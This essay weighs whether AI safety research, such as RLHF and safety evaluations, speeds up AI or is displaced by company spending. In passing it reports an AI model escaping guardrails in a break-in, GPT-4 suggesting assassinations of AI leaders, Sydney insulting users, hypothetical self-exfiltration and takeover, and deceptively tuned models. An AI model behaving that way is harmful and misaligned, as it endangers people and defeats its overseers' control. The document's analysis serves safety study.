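How much harm a week's acceleration does depends on what people would have done with the week. Christiano argued that holding AI back by keeping it less useful causes problems later, because people underestimate the systems for longer and progress then catches up abruptly. On the podcast he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, faster progress later would cancel half a year or more of the delay. He still thought the speed-up from ChatGPT was probably bad on balance, but much less bad than speeding up AI in general, because the launch had got governments talking about AI. He expected alignment research to significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it had sped up AI by as much as a year.

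He also said that if the only harm from faster progress were less time for alignment research, alignment research could never do more harm than good. This seems too strong, because a technique that saves the field one month of work but brings dangerous systems two months closer leaves the field a month worse off. He was more convincing when he said that people have other uses for the time, such as passing laws and preparing for authoritarian governments that misuse AI.

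Nielsen (2025) concluded in *ASI existential risk*, from the debate over Christiano's post, that alignment techniques will keep speeding up AI because they keep each generation of systems acceptable to customers, governments and the media. He doesn't estimate by how much. Getting advanced AI a few weeks sooner would be worth accepting if alignment research greatly reduced the main danger. But Nielsen thinks the main danger is the destructive power that advanced AI will give to whoever uses it, and that keeping the systems under control doesn't remove it. So his disagreement with Christiano is mostly about how much good alignment research does, and better estimates of the acceleration wouldn't settle it.

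### What two models and Sydney could show

Comparing two OpenAI models seemed to be a way to test whether supervised fine-tuning could have replaced RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and the model outputs that raters had scored highest. It trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, and noticed on the day ChatGPT came out that ChatGPT was much better.

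The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI said its models might be trained on different data, and it may have changed other things too. Besides, text-davinci-002 already used human ratings to choose which outputs to imitate, so the comparison tests the reinforcement learning step and provides little evidence about human feedback as a whole. Average scores on ordinary questions also don't measure how a chatbot behaves when thousands of strangers are trying to make it say something awful, which companies care about a great deal.

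Many such strangers used Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known by its codename Sydney. In February 2023 it insulted and argued with users. The writer Gwern Branwen inferred that it was an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned without RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that it was an early GPT-4, and OpenAI had reportedly warned the company that the model needed more training. Habryka took Sydney as an example of the next best alternative to RLHF, and thought it wasn't commercially viable. He offered to bet that with only more supervised training, the chatbot would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT did.

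But Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It could search the web, so users' accounts of its strangest conversations could end up in its input. A Microsoft manager said that in long conversations it lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next angry message instead of replying. It also repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those had RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft simply did the fine-tuning badly. When the company updated the chatbot around the start of March, the manager mentioned RLHF among several changes, so we can't isolate the effect of RLHF from the update either. Sydney is good evidence that a capable model with hasty fine-tuning can fail in public, but it doesn't show what careful fine-tuning could have done, which is what Habryka and Christiano disagreed about.

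### When others can use the lead

For Christiano, the most compelling argument against his early work on RLHF was that he could have waited until other people did it anyway, and spent the time on approaches that worked better with small models. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work very well with GPT-3, and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate, and methods that break a task into smaller parts, to give interesting results with Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger.

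This changes how to count an early start. Suppose, to invent an example, that you finish a technique in year 2 and that companies would have finished it in year 5. That looks like a lead of three years. But suppose also that models aren't good enough for any follow-up work until year 4. The useful lead runs from the later of the two dates, the one on which you finish and the one on which others can start building:

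useful lead = 5 − max(2, 4) = 1 year

If follow-up work were possible from year 1, the useful lead would be the full three years. If it had to wait until year 6, the formula would give a negative number, which counts as a useful lead of zero. If follow-up is possible in year 4, you could finish then instead of in year 2 without losing any useful lead, so you might do something else first. It would be wise to leave a margin for delays, though. Christiano planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of the next stage by the end of that year, and he later judged both schedules too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

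The harm from acceleration can be estimated the same way, using the date on which the technique starts to improve products instead of the date on which follow-up work can start. If products benefit from year 3, companies get better products 5 − max(2, 3) = 2 years early, in exchange for one useful year of research. If companies would have developed the technique as soon as it was profitable, products benefit only from year 5 and the commercial lead is zero. Christiano's account of RLHF is close to this second case, while Habryka thought companies would have left a profitable technique unused for some time. The commercial lead can't simply be subtracted from the research lead, since a year of follow-up research may be worth much more or much less than a year of better products.

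We can't calculate the value of an early start for RLHF, because nobody knows when companies would have developed it. Christiano said only that they would have done it later, when it mattered. The formula also leaves out what researchers learn while they wait for better models, any advantage of the cleaner method, and any company spending that the work displaces. A lead is also worth something only if people use it, so Christiano's case depends heavily on his claim about better-informed company staff.

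In a 2022 comment he said that he usually discouraged work on the bad behaviour left over from a model's original training on internet text. Many machine-learning researchers hoped to remove this behaviour by getting more out of each piece of human feedback, but he expected the problem to shrink as models improved. His 2023 post also warned against treating progress on RLHF as automatic progress on alignment. He was excited about work such as training AI to give correct answers where people can't easily judge them, preventing failures too rare to show up much in training, and studying cases where a model seems to know what people want but does something else. More capable models won't obviously solve these problems by themselves, and may make the first one harder by producing answers that fewer people can check.

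## Choosing between work companies will fund and work they will not

Even early safety work can add very little if companies respond by cutting their own. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple model of this displacement. In this model, a company with commercial reasons to do safety work keeps paying for it until another dollar spent on safety would earn no more than another dollar spent on capabilities.

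### How displacement works

Suppose a company is willing to spend $10 million a year on safety testing, and a charity pays for $1 million of the same tests and gives the company the results. The company still wants $10 million of testing in total, so it cuts its own spending to $9 million. The total amount of testing stays the same, and the company probably spends the $1 million it saved on making its models more capable.

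Displacement is complete in this example because the charity's tests are a perfect substitute for the company's and the company learns of them in time to change its budget. If the tests were only half as useful to the company, it would cut about half as much. The company also can't cut more than it planned to spend. If the charity paid for $12 million of tests, the total would rise by at least $2 million, and if the company had planned no tests, there would be nothing to displace. The model leaves out work that makes a company's own spending go further, such as a cheaper way of running tests, which might lead the company to run many more of them.

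The same reasoning applies to employees. The post's author argues that someone who trains a company's models not to take harmful actions has roughly no impact through that work, because the company would have hired someone else. If an equally good replacement would have cost more, the employee saves the company money. An outsider may save companies more, because they pay no salary and can all use the published results. But the author doesn't think these savings matter much while safety budgets are so small. Anyone who trusts a particular company to act well would count its savings as a benefit.

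The author also wrote that the argument applies much less to work that helps prevent catastrophe but does little for a company's business, and that some companies may spend money on preventing catastrophe for its own sake. An employee who cares about the outcome will probably do the job better than a replacement who cares about visible metrics. The replacement might improve a model's test scores by hiding its faults, and so produce a deceptive model.

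The author also doubted that ignoring displacement had led to many bad grants so far, because companies used to have little commercial reason to work on anything relevant to catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in gave them more reason, so a project that an AI company might produce within a couple of months is now a worse use of a grant than it used to be.

### A grant worked through

The post doesn't estimate how much of their own work companies cut when someone else funds it, so these figures are also invented. Suppose a funder has $1 million to spend on one of two projects. The first would make chatbots follow instructions more reliably. Companies want this, and they respond to the grant by cutting $0.8 million of their own work, leaving $0.2 million of extra work. The second would look for models that behave well only until they can do harm. Companies have little interest in this and cut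 only $0.1 million, leaving $0.9 million of extra work. To match the second project, the first must be 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as valuable per dollar of extra work.

The answer depends heavily on the first project's displacement rate:

| Displacement of the first grant | Extra work | Value per extra dollar needed to match the second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.5 million | 1.8 times |
| 80% | $0.2 million | 4.5 times |
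| 95% | $0.05 million | 18 times |

A funder who can't tell 80% displacement from 95% can't tell whether the hurdle is 4.5 or 18, and displacement seems hard to measure that precisely. A company that expects a charity to fund the work also has a reason to say it would never have paid for it.

The calculation so far ignores what companies do with the money they save. Call the value of an extra dollar of work a for the first project and b for the second, and suppose that each dollar moved into capabilities does harm h. The first grant is then worth 0.2a − 0.8h and the second 0.9b − 0.1h (in millions), and they are equal when

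a = 4.5b + 3.5h

If h is a tenth of b, the hurdle rises only from 4.5 to 4.85 times. If the company spends its savings on other safety work instead, the hurdle falls. In either case, the displacement rate probably matters more than any harm from the saved money speeding up AI, though the technique itself may also speed up AI by improving products.

A hurdle of 4.5 is high, but the first project could clear it. Companies may be ignoring the second project because it is unlikely to work. If the second has a 2% chance of producing anything useful, the first has a 20% chance, and the two successes would be equally valuable, the first is the better grant.

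### When the company's version will be poor

A company may spend a lot on a subject and still leave out the part that reduces risk. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments, charitable foundations and other public-interest bodies to support the alignment projects that reduce large-scale risk the most relative to how much they increase usefulness. It doesn't rule out projects that companies also want. Once a funder has supported the projects with the best ratio, its next best option may have considerable commercial value.

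The ratio can differ between two uses of the same technique. OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, then used it again to make the model less harmful. A funder who classed both rounds as "RLHF" would have missed the difference. According to Guest and colleagues, between the two rounds a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons.

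Safety evaluations are probably the clearest case for working in an area that companies already fund. A company that tests its own model usually wants to release it, and an easy test lets it do so sooner and with better publicity. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that employees who are supposed to raise the alarm may lose huge sums if they do, because they own shares in the company. Paying them in cash would remove that personal conflict, but their employer would still want to release the model.

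Outside evaluators can judge a model without profiting from its release, which a company can't do for itself. Counting companies' evaluation papers therefore overstates how well they cover the subject. But outside evaluators can easily lose their independence. If the company chooses them, pays them and decides which models they may see, their tests may be as easy to pass as the company's own.

An easy outside test could even do harm. Guest and colleagues worried that alignment work might give people a false sense of security and lead them to skip precautions they would otherwise take. They recommended external auditors as one remedy, but warned that important faults might be hard to detect. They also wanted researchers to say whether a method will keep working as AI becomes more capable. For an evaluator, this means explaining which dangerous behaviour the test could have missed, even though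 the company would rather announce a simple pass.

### Choosing work because companies will adopt it

Some people recommend nearly the opposite of the rule, favoring safety work that companies have a commercial reason to adopt, because research that no company uses may protect nobody. An "alignment tax" is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. Supporters of this strategy look for methods with a negative tax, which make a system both safer and more useful. They cite RLHF as an early example, without claiming that it solves alignment.

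Some alignment researchers expect companies to build more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, so they want methods that even a reckless developer would choose. If a voluntary safety measure slows development, cautious companies adopt it, reckless ones don't, and the cautious ones may fall behind. Some people conclude that the safety movement should spend more on regulation, but this is also an argument for methods with a "negative alignment tax", meaning a net benefit to the developer, because they don't put companies that adopt them at a disadvantage.

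People who want more safety start-ups also argue that a researcher on grants can spend years on the wrong problem as long as funders remain persuaded, whereas a start-up without customers soon learns that something is wrong. A start-up may also find places to add safeguards that a model developer would miss. For example, a card payment passes through several companies besides the bank, and these other companies can stop fraud too. An AI agent's action may likewise pass through several companies' software, and any of them could check it. Start-ups also have access to more money. By one estimate, venture capital investment in AI reached about $190 billion in 2025, and one start-up raised $180 million in a single funding round, about as much as some of the biggest funders of AI safety give away in a year.

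One answer to the displacement argument is that markets can leave profitable gaps open for years. People could pay online in the 1990s, but accepting payments didn't become really easy for software developers until Stripe was founded in 2010. A safety product that arrives six months early might also matter a great deal. This is a fair objection to assuming that companies will do everything that pays. But a famous success doesn't show how long a typical gap lasts, which a researcher needs to know to estimate how much sooner their work would arrive than a company's.

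Critics reply that a product can sell well without reducing the danger they care about. RLHF, for example, can leave faults that raters don't recognise. One critic pointed out that a developer could use human feedback to train either a moderator that removes spambots or more persuasive spambots, and thought the spambots would be easier to train. Supporters answered that without methods like RLHF, models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. Preventing that is a real benefit, but it doesn't address the worry about hidden faults. Companies will probably adopt a method with a negative tax, but researchers still have to show that it reduces the risk they are worried about.

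Companies may also do little to reward safety. According to *AI safety has 12 months left*, the safety movement bet that users, regulators and investors would care about a focus on safety, and lost. This seems too sweeping for products that protect the buyer. A business has an obvious reason to pay for software that stops an agent leaking its data, but much less reason to pay for protection against harms that would fall mostly on other people.

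Start-ups can also drift from their original purpose. One critic said that AI safety companies almost always end up making things worse. A supporter agreed that the strongest example was Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now builds some of the most capable models, but knew of too few others to call it a pattern. The supporter also said Anthropic had used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

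### When safer systems lead to riskier decisions

A method that makes a system safer can still increase total risk if it leads a company to release the system. Guest and colleagues called this the "dangerous valley" problem, and *When is AI safety research harmful* contains a similar argument. A developer bears only part of the harm from an accident, so it will accept more risk than is good for society.

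Suppose a company would earn $1 billion from releasing a system and lose $10 billion in a disaster. It will release the system once the chance of disaster falls below 10%. Suppose society would gain $5 billion from the release but lose $1,000 billion in a disaster, so that the release is worthwhile only if the chance is below 0.5%. If safety researchers reduce the risk from 15% to 8%, the company will release a system it would otherwise have held back, and society will face an expected loss of $80 billion in return for $5 billion. The figures are invented, but any large gap between the company's losses and society's would give a similar result.

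If the company would have released the system at 15% anyway, the same research would have prevented a lot of expected harm. So the argument depends on whether companies are holding back for safety reasons. *Notes on risk compensation* discusses people's tendency to use safer systems more dangerously. Its best-known example is a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by taking more risks. One commenter doubted that this applied to AI, because developers weren't showing any "meaningful restraint". If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't make them less cautious.

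OpenAI and Anthropic showed some restraint when they paused training after the incidents of summer 2026. The pauses lasted only weeks, so they don't show that either company would hold back a profitable model for long. But they weaken the commenter's reply, especially for work that would help a company end a pause. Guest and colleagues suggested licensing as a remedy, which would let a regulator block a release that carried more risk than society would accept. Researchers could then reduce risk without leaving the company to decide how much was acceptable.

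### Whether preventing incidents prevents regulation

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* also makes a more contentious argument, about public warnings. When AI systems visibly misbehave, companies and governments worry more and put more effort into safety. The extra effort reduces incidents, so people worry less and the effort falls again. The author compares this to a thermostat. Effort settles at whatever level seems adequate given the problems people can see, which may be far too low if the worst problems are hidden.

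On this view, safety work can fail to help even if no company would have done it otherwise. Suppose a charity pays for a technique that prevents a minor break-in. The break-in would have frightened companies into doing more safety work, or governments into requiring it, and now neither happens. On the same view, companies and governments react slowly and unevenly, and a large incident can come suddenly after a quiet period.

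The advice depends on how capable AI is. While AI systems couldn't take over the world even without controls, the author would prefer companies not to use control techniques, because these might prevent incidents that would serve as useful warnings. Once only controls prevent a takeover, companies need them in place. Later still, AI systems will be able to take over despite the controls, so by then they must be aligned or willing to accept correction. The author is more positive about ambitious alignment research and methods of verifying an international treaty, since neither does much to prevent visible incidents in the meantime.

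The author said that preventing early warnings does little harm, partly because small incidents may lead companies to prevent larger ones. Even so, the argument holds only if incidents alarm people with the power to act, those people respond with good rules in time, and somebody recognises when controls become essential. The author was unsure how long companies would need to put those controls in place. If they need a year and the warning comes six months before the controls are essential, waiting would be a disastrous mistake.

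Some evidence suggests that incidents prompt politicians to act. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI #179 Part 2* quotes a statement in which Lieu cited the break-in as an example of a model escaping its guardrails. But he also cited models with inadequate guardrails, so the incident wasn't his only reason, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

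What people learn from an incident also depends on who explains it. One commenter on warning shots argued that unless people already understand the risk of losing control of AI, politicians will respond to a break-in by regulating cybersecurity. The equilibrium post offers some support for this. Its author has a friend who advises politicians in Germany and found that they were often shocked when he explained the Hugging Face incident in detail. If they hadn't understood it from the news, explaining that incident better might achieve more than another incident would.

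In a separate discussion, a commenter argued that AI's obvious mistakes were giving humanity more time. The reply was that fewer mistakes might make it slightly harder to win public support for a pause, but probably wouldn't change the course of AI much, since money and national security drive the race. This also counts against relying on incidents, because if those pressures are so strong, a few more break-ins may not overcome them either.

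Incidents harm people who never agreed to take the risk. The author's example of a useful warning is an AI that copies itself out of its developer's computers and hacks data centres and cryptocurrencies before someone contains it, but nobody can promise that it would be contained. Keeping a working technique from companies that need it is also different from declining to fund one, and would need a much stronger argument than this.

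Researchers can also produce warnings without letting anyone be harmed. An evaluator can show a dangerous behaviour in a closed test, and monitoring can reveal an attempted break-in as well as stop it. The public learns of the attempt only if the company discloses it, so a law requiring disclosure would preserve some of the warnings that the author fears losing. The author accepts that demonstrations raise awareness, but worries that early demonstrations could lead companies to fix problems before they become alarming.

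### What employees, independent researchers and funders should weigh

The effect of taking a safety job at an AI company depends on who would otherwise take it. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt argued that safety teams mainly make companies look safer, which weakens the case for restricting those companies. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours disagreed, and thought that working at such a company, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. A commenter on Remmelt's post asked whether he would prefer companies to hire less capable or less worried people.

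That question is hard for Remmelt to answer if the company will fill the job anyway. But this point supports taking the job only if the candidate's greater worry changes what they do at work. An employee who spends their days improving the numbers management watches will achieve much the same as a less worried replacement would. The case for taking the job is better for someone who can choose neglected projects, or object to a release without fearing for the value of their shares. One critic of lab safety work suggested that such employees should keep in close contact with people outside the companies. They can also donate part of a high salary, and the value of those donations doesn't depend on their research being neglected.

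Independent researchers can choose their subjects more freely but usually have less computing power and less access to the newest models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to companies and better-resourced non-profits. A lone researcher who tries to improve a leading model's training may therefore produce a worse version of work the company will finish first. Independent researchers have a better chance with work that needs little computing power, or that people will believe only if it comes from outside the company. If a finding would help both safety and capabilities, Guest and colleagues suggested that researchers could share it only with groups working to reduce risk, perhaps through government AI safety institutes, instead of publishing or abandoning it.

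A funder can spread money over several approaches, so it need not treat the rule as a ban. It can estimate displacement for each grant and then, as Guest and colleagues recommend, ask outside experts how the grant might increase risk. It can also make a grant for commercially useful work more worthwhile by paying for the part the company would skip, such as publishing failures as well as successes.

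The equilibrium post recommends that funders support advocacy about catastrophic risk and work on treaty verification, which it describes as much more underfunded than technical safety. Technology companies would probably respond by spending more on lobbying, so charities would face a different form of displacement. The post predicts that advocates would still gain, because the public distrusts the companies and the companies would have to spend money to match them. That may be right, but a funder who discounts technical grants because of how companies will respond should discount advocacy grants for the same reason.
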